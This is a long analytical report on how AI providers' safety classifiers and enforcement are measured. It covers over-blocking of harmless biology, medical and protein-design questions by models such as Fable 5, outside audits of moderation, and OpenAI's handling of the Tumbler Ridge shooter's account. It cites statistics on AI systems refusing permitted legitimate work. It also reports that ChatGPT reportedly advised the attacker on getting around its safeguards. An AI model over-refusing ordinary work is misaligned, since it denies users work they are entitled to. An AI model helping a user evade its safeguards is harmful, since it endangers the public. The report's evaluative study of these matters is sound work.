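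Anthropic's tests from May 2025 show how much depends on this choice. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public set used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic counted these blocks as evidence that the classifiers worked, although it noted that both sets leave out the most dangerous material. In the retraining experiment, it counted blocks on graduate-level biology questions as false positives. A virologist might need answers to questions from any of these sets, and a block would have the same effect on them in each case.

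Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 shows the same effect in a product. As of September 2026, Anthropic ranks biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but also advises against using either model for professional biology research. Both statements can be true, because a fallback on a virology question that the rules cover doesn't count as a false positive.

Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests, including those it blocks correctly, so the virologist has to pay for them. Anthropic ranks biology the same way on its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Users can't tell from a ranking alone whether one harmless biology question in 50 gets blocked or one in 5,000.

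An average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a system refuses 500 of a million requests, or 0.05%. If virologists sent 1,000 of those requests and received 400 of the refusals, the system would refuse 40% of their requests and about 0.01% of everyone else's.

The provider's rules affect recall too. Anthropic's first deployed classifiers covered only biological weapons, so a dangerous chemistry question that got through would not have counted as a false negative. Leaving dangerous content out of the rules can therefore make a classifier's recall look better. Rules broad enough to prohibit harmless content can make its false-positive rate look better, because blocking that content then counts as correct.

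Developers still need to measure errors against their own rules to know whether a classifier has learned them. They may also be right to block some harmless virology if they can't reliably separate it from dangerous work. But these error rates don't measure whether the rules are sensible. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy boundaries can conflict with expert assessments, especially on dual-use technologies, and says it prefers to err on the side of caution.

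A more useful figure for virologists would be the share of their legitimate requests that get blocked, whether or not the rules allow the block. Companies with trusted-access programmes could estimate it because they already know which users are working scientists. With those users' consent, they could run the public classifier on their requests without acting on the results.

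## What outsiders have found by testing the chatbots

Anyone with an account can send questions to a chatbot and record which ones it answers. In this kind of black-box test, the tester sees the questions and answers but not the system's rules, scores or logs. In June and July 2026, testers found that Claude Fable 5 was blocking high-school biology and medical exam questions, but they couldn't tell from the results whether Anthropic intended this. Most of the testing concerns biology. Violence is harder to test from outside because providers make the most serious decisions after the conversation, where testers can't see them.

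### The 120-question probe of Fable 5

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test from June 2026. The testers took 120 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a public benchmark, with 15 from each of eight subjects. They put each question to Fable 5 in a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked only for the letter of the answer. As a control, they ran the same questions through Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus answered all 120.

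| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 | Blocked by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses detect chemicals, neither of which any plausible weapons rule would need to cover.

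Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 45%. The interval assumes a random sample, but the testers used the first 15 questions in each subject. The 36% average also depends on which subjects they chose. All 43 blocked questions came from four subjects, in which Fable 5 blocked 72% of the 60 questions.

The testers emphasized that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions. With only 15 questions in each subject, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the classifier treated both subjects alike. It's safer to conclude that the classifier blocked most questions in both and barely distinguished school lessons from research.

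The probe is informal and not peer-reviewed, and the testers asked each question only once. It also predates the August revision of the biology classifier. No one appears to have published a repeat with the same questions, although it would take little effort and could test Anthropic's claim of an 85% cut in biology fallbacks. If the 32 blocks outside virology fell by that much and the virology blocks stayed, a repeat would produce about 16 blocks instead of 43.

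### Medical exams and rare diseases

A larger test from July 2026 found the same kind of over-blocking in medicine. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biomedical questions to Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5. Fable 5 refused 1,945 of 6,845 questions, or 28%. On the four text-only sets, the other models refused at most 0.4% of the questions.

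The refusal rate varied widely between question sets. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble those in the US medical licensing exam. Most of these refusals were in the part of the exam that covers basic science. Calculated from the shares in the paper, the refusal rate was about 30% for basic-science questions and 3% for the rest. The other three models each answered most of the refused questions correctly, so those questions were not especially hard.

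On RareBench, where a model has to suggest ten diagnoses for a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. When the researchers resubmitted the refused cases in plainer words, without telling the model that it was a clinical decision support system, Fable 5 answered 104 of them. The new wording may have helped, but the researchers did not retry the original wording, so Fable 5 might have answered some of the 104 on a second attempt anyway.

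They also tested five explanations for the RareBench refusals, including the length of the symptom list and whether it mentioned early death. The area of medicine was the best predictor, but it didn't predict every case. For example, of three patients with Marfan syndrome, Fable 5 answered for two and refused for the third.

The paper leaves open whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused the refusals, but the researchers argue that if it did, it was acting well outside its stated purpose. Anthropic's later statements largely settle the question by explaining that the broad block was deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so that a request had to look "very clearly safe" to get through. The researchers couldn't have known from the refusals alone that the block was deliberate.

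Developers have to set up the fallback to Opus themselves, and without it a flagged request returns a refusal. None of the refused questions fell back to Opus, and the paper is also wrong to treat this as a departure from Anthropic's documentation.

### What benchmark companies recorded

Companies that compare AI models triggered the same classifiers while measuring Fable 5's ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), which had access before the public release, recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, and on 2% of a separate set of tasks that resemble ordinary professional work. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. These figures are compatible because they cover different mixes of work and a session can contain many requests.

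*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says that another company, Vals AI, reported nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. That figure needs some caution because Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* mentions only "a high rate of refusals". The figure also seems to conflict with the MMLU probe, in which Fable 5 answered every question about computer security. The results probably differ because the MMLU questions tested textbook knowledge, while some of Vals AI's tasks required practical work on a computer.

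Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus answering the questions it refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of them. On Vals AI's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A business that looked only at the overall index would hardly notice the classifiers, even though they might make the model unusable for a scientist.

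Some blocks were also easy to miss. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, and Opus sometimes took over halfway through. The software recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus's work and undercounted the blocks. In the MMLU probe, which also used Claude Code, a block appeared as an error message instead.

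Tests after the August revision still found many refusals. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says refusals "remain frequent" on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the model refused all of the company's long biology tasks and nearly all of its biosecurity and therapeutics tasks. LatchBio's tasks are the kind of professional biology that Anthropic still meant to block. Neither test shows whether patients and students now get more answers.

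### Matched questions across 19 models

To find out whether a model refuses the right things, a tester has to compare harmless questions with dangerous ones that are otherwise alike. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models this way in May 2026, before Fable 5's release. The researchers, who all work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. One version concerned an ordinary human protein, another a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the last a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. If a model refused only some versions, the protein was probably the reason. Each model received every question five times.

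The researchers also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful purpose, which any model with working safeguards should refuse. They have not published the wording. The table shows the refusal rates of six models.

| Model | Ordinary human proteins | Highest-risk proteins | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
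| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |

Across all 19 models, the refusal rate for questions about ordinary human proteins ranged from 0% to 91.5%, so whether a biologist got an answer to the same harmless question depended heavily on the provider.

A high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model recognises danger. To measure this, Weidener and colleagues used a statistic called Youden's J:

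- J = share of highest-risk questions refused − share of harmless questions refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses every question or none. Kimi refused the most questions overall and scored 0.038. Grok scored 0.787, the best of the 19 models.

However, the ranking depends on what a model should refuse. The highest-risk questions still described legitimate research, and a provider could reasonably want its model to answer some of them. If the formula uses the openly harmful requests instead, Gemini's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Outsiders who calculate such a score must draw their own line between allowed and prohibited content, just as the developers do.

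Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the questions about ordinary human proteins, and Opus 4.7 refused three quarters. The newer version refused 23 questions that the older one usually answered, and 21 of these were harmless. No question changed in the other direction. Both versions refused every highest-risk question, so Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression.

That verdict may be too harsh, because the test contained no jailbreaks and a provider might accept more false positives to make a safeguard harder to bypass. But the test does show that users who moved from one version to the next stopped getting answers to some harmless questions.

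The test covers only protein design, and a model that refuses to redesign an enzyme may still explain how enzymes work. No equivalent test exists for chemistry, where the best comparable evidence is the MMLU probe, in which 9 of 15 questions were blocked.

### Audits of election answers and Twitch comments

Researchers have used similar methods to audit other kinds of moderation, and two of these audits show how CBRN classifiers could be tested. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots about the 2024 European and US elections and looked for the standard message that appears when a separate safeguard blocks the answer. Google's Gemini blocked 98% of the election questions, while ChatGPT blocked very few.

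To test Microsoft's Copilot, the researchers wrote 100 questions in English, translated them into nine other languages and asked each version twice, for a total of 2,000 queries. Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. It blocked 96% of the questions about the US election in English and 20% in German. Testing only in English would have made the safeguard look strict and fairly consistent.

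The MMLU probe and *RefusalBench* used questions in English, so they can't show whether the models respond differently to a biology student who writes in Greek. Testers could find out by translating harmless questions.

Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues asked Copilot 50 of the European questions again in four languages. It blocked 30% of them in English, down from 90%, and 28% in Polish, down from 80%, so the results of the first round were already out of date. They discovered the change by chance and couldn't find out why it had happened or whether Microsoft had intended it.

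In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) more thoroughly audited AutoMod, the tool that filters chat messages on the video platform Twitch. They set up channels that nobody else could see, so that strangers wouldn't read the hateful messages. One automated account posted comments from public research collections, another recorded which ones appeared, and a third received Twitch's notices about those AutoMod had caught.

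People had already labelled the comments as hateful or harmless, so the researchers could measure how often AutoMod missed hateful comments and how often it blocked harmless ones. It caught 22% of the hateful comments. It also blocked 89.5% of a set of harmless sentences that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses. At the strictest setting, it blocked 98.5% of these sentences.

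The researchers also tested whether AutoMod considers a whole conversation. It blocked 35 of the 100 hateful messages they sent, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. This suggests that AutoMod judges each message separately. A similar test could show whether a chatbot's CBRN classifier reacts differently to a harmless question after several other questions about pathogens.

Twitch was unusually well suited to an audit because it let the researchers adjust the filters and showed them the category and words behind each block. Even so, some messages disappeared without reaching either the chat or AutoMod, and the researchers concluded that an earlier, undocumented filter had probably removed them. Chatbot providers reveal much less about each block, so an extra filter like this would be harder to notice.

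### What the results can't explain

Black-box tests are good at finding inconsistencies, harmless questions that get blocked, and changes over time, but much weaker at explaining them. If a chatbot blocks 40 of 100 test questions in June and 10 of the same questions in September, the tester can't tell whether the provider changed the rules, the classifier, the threshold or the model.

The cause of a single block can be just as hard to identify. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling reports that Fable 5 switched to Opus at the start of nearly every session on his account, even when he typed only "Hello". The trigger could have been text from his files or stored memory, since Anthropic checks both, or something about his account. Famulare had no way to tell, and another tester who typed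 "Hello" might never see the problem.

It is also hard to measure how often ordinary requests are blocked, because blocks are so rare. Anthropic reported that one of its systems flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An outsider who sent 20,000 typical requests to such a system would expect about 10 flags. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.09%. Outsiders therefore learn more by testing subjects where blocks are common, but they can infer little from those results about the average user.

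A tester could write like someone planning an attack and record what the chatbot says, but for violence the reply is only a small part of what matters. A ban would show that the provider had reacted, but not whether a person had read the conversation. If nothing happened, the tester wouldn't know whether the classifier had missed the messages or a reviewer had read them and dismissed the case. Alerts to parents are an exception because they reach somebody outside the company, so Common Sense Media could report on their delays.

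### Testers who look like misusers

Testers have to send a classifier dangerous requests to find out how much dangerous content it misses. The more realistic the requests are, the more the tester looks like someone the classifier is meant to stop. Under its normal enforcement process, OpenAI banned even the specialists who tested ChatGPT agent for the company, and an outsider testing without permission might not get a banned account back.

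Shukla and colleagues ran into this problem on Twitch. They kept to Twitch's limits on how fast accounts can send messages, but Twitch repeatedly banned their accounts, and they needed 30 developer accounts to finish the audit. They acknowledge that the messages broke Twitch's terms of service. They relied on a US court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, for legal protection and told Twitch about their findings before publication.

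Opening new accounts is an awkward solution when testing chatbots, because OpenAI tries to ban those too. Testing from a single account can distort the results, because both OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict what a suspicious account gets. After enough alarming questions, a tester may be measuring how the provider treats suspicious users rather than the public.

Testing how a chatbot handles violence could also harm other people. If the tester plays a would-be attacker convincingly, trained staff have to spend time on an invented threat, and the provider might report it to the police. Shukla and colleagues could keep their messages from reaching strangers, but a chatbot user can't prevent the provider's reviewers from seeing a conversation.

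These constraints make the public evidence one-sided. Outsiders have measured over-blocking many times because harmless exam questions are free, legal and safe to publish. They have much less evidence about dangerous requests that get through. *RefusalBench* includes only 15 openly harmful requests, and the researchers scored only whether a model refused. To judge how much an answer would help an attacker, they would have needed expert reviewers and secure storage for dangerous text.

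Testers may be unwilling to send a provider even harmless questions if those questions need to stay private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. Tracking a classifier over several years poses a similar difficulty, because the questions have to stay the same for the results to be comparable, but the provider receives a copy in the first round.

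## What enforcement cases have revealed

Most of what outsiders know about how a provider decides whether to call the police comes from one case. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence and decided not to tell the police. About eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Journalists, a privacy regulator, the provincial government and dozens of plaintiffs have since tried to find out how the company decided. They have learned that the automated detection worked and that staff disagreed about what to do next, but the criteria used to settle the disagreement are still mostly secret.

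### The account that OpenAI banned

Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations and about a dozen employees reviewed them. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards for doing so. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and the company permanently banned the account.

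On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. It also acknowledged that she had returned to ChatGPT through a second account. In April Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised in a public letter for not alerting the police.

The classifier identified a dangerous user, as intended, and people read what she had written. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the decision that followed, but it might have helped with the second account, which OpenAI apparently failed to connect to the first in time. British Columbia says the company held identifying details for the user, including IP addresses and an approximate location for both accounts (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). An approximate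 location is weak evidence that two accounts belong to one person, but it is stronger in a town of about 2,400 people.

Accounts of the staff review differ. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province attributes the recommendation to the whole review team. In the Wall Street Journal's account, a dozen employees were divided. All three versions could be true if a small team examined the account first and other staff joined the discussion later. OpenAI's leaders sided with the majority if only two of the twelve employees wanted to call the police, but they overruled the people whose job was to assess the risk if the whole review team wanted to.

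### Credible, but perhaps not imminent

An OpenAI spokeswoman said that a report to the police would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". If the plaintiffs are right that reviewers already considered the threat credible, the unmet requirement was probably imminence. The attack came about eight months after the ban, which few people would call imminent. OpenAI may therefore have applied its standard correctly when it did not report someone who went on to kill.

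Banning a user makes a test of imminence harder to apply. Once OpenAI closes an account, it stops receiving that person's conversations unless it finds a new account, so it may never see a vague threat become an immediate one. Waiting for that change makes more sense for a company that can keep monitoring the user. Because OpenAI's policy is to revoke access as soon as it finds a serious violation, the time of the ban may be its last good opportunity to warn anyone.

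OpenAI now says it would refer such an account to the police, according to Mint. Yet the standard that OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires a risk to be both imminent and credible, so the company must have changed how it interprets those words or what evidence it accepts for them. OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible, and someone who had read only the written standard could not have predicted that the company would not report the account in 2025 but would in 2026.

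The claim is also easy to make now that the outcome is known. A more convincing test would be to give reviewers a mix of old cases without the outcomes and see whether they refer this one, and how many harmless users they also refer.

### How the referral standard was set

OpenAI staff met in summer 2025, around the time of the ban, and went through about ten cases to work out referral criteria. Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year, far fewer than its investigators wanted. In arguing for greater privacy, the legal team reportedly echoed views Altman had expressed inside the company.

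OpenAI had already treated similar cases differently. It told the police about a Tennessee student who seemed to be using ChatGPT to prepare an attack on a school, but it did not report the Texas teenager who uploaded a school map and photographs of himself with a gun during his role-play. This is perhaps because the student seemed to be planning an attack, while the teenager seemed to be fantasising. If so, OpenAI must have given the map and photographs little weight.

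Ten cases is a small number from which to write a rule of this kind. Even if reviewers considered only five yes-or-no questions (whether the user has a weapon, names a target, gives a date, is a minor and includes details from real life), there would be 32 possible combinations of answers. Ten cases can cover at most ten of them. Reviewers would have to extrapolate to the rest, and two careful people could disagree. Discussing real cases is still a reasonable way to start, because people who agree on a phrase such as "imminent risk" have to find out whether they mean the same thing by it.

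OpenAI's reasons for caution are privacy and the distress that unannounced police visits can cause. Both have some merit, because most people who write alarming things to a chatbot never attack anyone. Users who expect a police visit may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help.

But OpenAI's own terms apparently didn't rule out disclosure on privacy grounds. Tom's Hardware reports that the privacy policy in force outside the United States and the EU in June 2025 allowed the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy didn't require this, and OpenAI chose to protect privacy instead.

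The distress of a police visit is also harder to weigh in this case. Officers had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and firearms were once temporarily removed from the house. OpenAI presumably knew none of this, and the police didn't know about the chats. A conversation that looked ambiguous to the company might have looked much more serious to an officer who knew about the guns.

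British Columbia goes further and argues that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but the police already knew about the mental-health concerns and the firearms. Whether a report about her chats would have led them to do more depends on what the law allowed them to do with it.

### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would make about 800 a year, which is 27 to 53 times the 15 to 30 that the Wall Street Journal reported. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from unnamed people and the newer one from the company, and the two may count different things. OpenAI announced its figure in a post about violence, but Bot Mutiny notes that the post doesn't break it down by outcome or place, or give a number for an earlier quarter.

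User growth can't explain most of the increase. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users in 2025, and 27 times as many would exceed the world's population. The total alone doesn't show what else changed.

| Possible cause of the increase | Figures that would test it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI refers cases that it would previously have closed | Share of investigated cases that end in a referral, before and after |
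| Its systems find more dangerous users | Number of cases that reach an investigator, before and after |
| Users write about violence more often | Flags per million users from an unchanged classifier |
| OpenAI counts more kinds of referral | Referrals by type of harm |

OpenAI's total also doesn't show whether the additional referrals did any good, because it doesn't separate people who would have attacked someone from people who wouldn't have. In a hypothetical example, a company refers 20 users a year, of whom 5 would have attacked someone. It then relaxes its standard and refers 800, of whom 8 would have. The police now hear about three more attackers each year, but also about 777 more people who wouldn't have attacked anyone. People would disagree about whether that tradeoff is acceptable. If 200 of the 800 would have attacked someone, nearly everyone would accept it.

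OpenAI's post links to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference. Such examples can show that some referrals help, but the company chose them, and readers could infer little about the rest from two successes among more than 200 referrals.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of the company's police referrals in the third quarter. US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it, and an image can be illegal whatever the user intended. A referral over violence usually depends on judging what someone will do next.

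The same page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in those six months. Authorities initiate these requests, so most concern people whom somebody already suspects. A referral from the company can give the police a name they have never heard. This makes referrals potentially more useful, but an innocent person may also come to police attention only because of something they typed.

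OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027, with updates every six months. According to Constantin and Bot Mutiny, it will explain how the company detects and investigates threats, with anonymised examples and some data. The first edition covers the second half of 2026, so readers won't be able to compare OpenAI's decisions before and after Tumbler Ridge unless the company adds figures for 2025.

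### Attempts to obtain the records

Several public bodies and private parties have asked for information about the case, with different powers and for different purposes.

| Who | What they want | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's privacy commissioner | OpenAI's policies and practices, and its products' interactions with the attacker | OpenAI is challenging the commissioner's order in court |
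| The provincial government and the school district | The chat history, compensation and changes to ChatGPT | Their lawsuit in California is pending |
| Victims' families and survivors | Compensation | Their lawsuits in California are pending |
| Dow Jones, publisher of the Wall Street Journal | Public access to the sealed court documents | The judge ordered most of them released, so its request became moot |

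The commissioner's request may be the most useful for understanding the criteria, because it covers policies as well as conversations. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the commissioner's office first asked for the information in February and OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June, and in September it ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI applied to the province's Supreme Court for judicial review, which would decide whether the office acted lawfully. The office announced the challenge on 30 October.

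Even if the commissioner wins, the findings may not explain the referral decision, because the investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence behaviour. The office could read OpenAI's criteria for contacting the police and still have no reason to publish them.

The province also asked for the chat history, but OpenAI refused to share it, Attorney General Niki Sharma said on 21 September when she announced the lawsuit (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). At that time OpenAI had given the logs only to the RCMP. The province accuses the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. OpenAI responded that it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

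British Columbia cites OpenAI's own publications against it, including the privacy policy and the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The province points to guidance that ChatGPT should assume good intentions, and to the date OpenAI added a firm rule against violence, December 2025. The province would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published less. This supports the suspicion that legal risk discourages companies from publishing exact criteria, although it doesn't show that OpenAI withheld anything for that reason.

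The families and survivors began suing earlier. Seven cases followed in April, and teachers, students and a principal filed more on 2 September. By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits, including the province's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". If so, OpenAI had a label that distinguished planning an attack from describing violence, a distinction that the public categories of its moderation endpoint do not make. The system, or whoever assigned the label, would then have already made part of the judgement that staff later debated.

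The plaintiffs and OpenAI also disagree about who made the final decision. The plaintiffs say that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made it and that the company put its reputation before public safety. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision and said that the investigators do not report to him. No court has yet tested either account. The dispute matters for judging the criteria because a standard applied by investigators may work quite differently when executives responsible for public relations can overrule them.

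### OpenAI's defence

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental-health care, gun laws and schools, and because many witnesses and records were there. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the events before the attack took place in Canada and the decision not to report was made in the United States.

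On 18 November the company and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. They argued, among other things, that the free speech protections of the US First Amendment cover conversations with chatbots as they do books and video games. This argument seems aimed mainly at the claim that ChatGPT's answers encouraged the attacker. It applies less obviously to the decision not to call the police, which was conduct rather than something ChatGPT wrote.

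OpenAI defends that decision by arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. California courts have held that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

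People may tell a chatbot, like a therapist, things they tell nobody else. But a therapist knows a limited number of patients and is trained to assess them, while OpenAI learns of most threats through automated flags across a vast number of conversations. A duty to warn would probably lead the company to refer more users, including many harmless ones, because it could be sued for staying silent. Without such a duty, the company can set its own standard and change it without telling anyone.

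The motion also affects what the public may learn. In ruling on it, a US court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would justify a lawsuit. If the judge dismisses the cases, the plaintiffs may never reach discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents. In discovery, the plaintiffs could ask for records such as the "structured criteria" for assessing risk and any minutes of the summer 2025 meeting. If the cases go ahead, OpenAI could still settle or ask the judge to keep such records confidential.

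### The ruling on the chat logs

OpenAI withheld the conversations until 3 December 2026, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of its request to keep them sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the RCMP's investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy considerations in British Columbia. Corley accepted none of these reasons and noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for the documents to stay secret. British Columbia opposed sealing them, and the RCMP took no position before the court.

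The judge also considered that much of the information was already public. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions one example, a September report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get around its safeguards. If the report is right, the chatbot's training failed in the same conversations that the monitoring system detected.

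Corley ordered the parties to file the complaints without most of their redactions by 8 December. She allowed redactions in the complaints only for practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons and for one person's name. For a separate exhibit containing the complete logs, she gave the two sides seven days to discuss which parts to redact and another fourteen to file a joint request.

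Corley separated dangerous technical information from the rest of the record, and a provider could do much the same with its criteria. Her ruling concerned court documents, and the public's right of access to those doesn't extend to a company's internal rules. But it shows that removing the hazardous passages from a violent conversation can leave enough for the public to judge how the company responded.

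The logs should let outsiders judge for themselves whether the threat looked credible in June 2025, although anyone reading them now will know what followed. They will be less useful for working out OpenAI's threshold for referring conversations. That would require comparing them with conversations the company did refer, such as the Tennessee student's, and with others it decided not to refer. The lawsuits don't give the public access to those.

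### A different response to suspected biological weapons work

The Tumbler Ridge documents concern only OpenAI and only violence. Anthropic has faced a related problem with users who may have been researching biological weapons. Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older models, according to Leong's article on the company's threat report.

Restricting a user to a less capable model makes sense when a provider can't tell what the user intends. In biology, much of the danger comes from the information itself, so a less capable model reduces the risk. An innocent scientist loses some useful answers but doesn't have to deal with the police. Anthropic can also keep monitoring a restricted account, which it couldn't do after a ban.

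The method would have been of little use in June 2025. Someone who already has access to a gun doesn't need an advanced model to carry out a shooting, so switching them to a weaker one would do little to prevent it. The referral standard matters much more for violence because the provider may have to choose between keeping the user under observation and telling someone who can intervene.

### Which cases become public

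People outside a company usually learn of an enforcement decision when somebody gets hurt, an employee talks to a journalist or a lawyer files a complaint. All three tend to expose cases in which the company did too little. Nobody would have sued OpenAI over Van Rootselaar's account if she had never attacked anyone, and the conversations would probably have remained private.

Suppose a company investigates 1,000 worrying users in a year and refers 30 to the police. Two of the 970 it doesn't refer later commit violence. Those two cases lead to lawsuits and news reports, while the other 968 remain unknown. Someone who followed the news would conclude that the company's decisions not to refer users lead to violence, although only about 0.2% of them did. That reader also could not tell whether the 968 were obviously harmless or whether some had looked as dangerous as the two.

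The Texas case is a partial exception, because it became public even though employees knew of no violence by the teenager. But the people who disclosed it were familiar with OpenAI's internal disputes, and some employees were frustrated at the time that the company reported so little. These sources had more reason to describe a case that OpenAI perhaps should have reported than one in which it sent the police to the wrong house.

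Mistaken referrals are less likely to become public. A family that the police visited without good reason may not want publicity, and may not know that a chatbot company prompted the visit. OpenAI's critics can therefore point to eight deaths, while the harm the company says it wants to avoid goes mostly unseen. This gives OpenAI a strong incentive to refer more people, whether or not the additional referrals prevent any violence.

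## What providers must disclose and what users can contest

Most laws that require AI companies to disclose safety information cover general policies, not the rules or error rates of a particular classifier. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online services moderate content, goes further by requiring counts of enforcement decisions and some indication of how often automated systems are wrong. But the EU adopted it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it is unclear how much of a chatbot conversation it covers. Users can appeal a ban, but if a classifier blocks a single message, they can usually only rephrase it or send feedback.

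### Which parts of ChatGPT the Digital Services Act covers

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people using its search function at 159.1 million. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a monthly average of 185.6 million for the six months to September.

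The stricter duties apply from January 2027. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to public security, minors and users' well-being, and give vetted researchers access to data. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* adds that independent auditors must check this work every year and that fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

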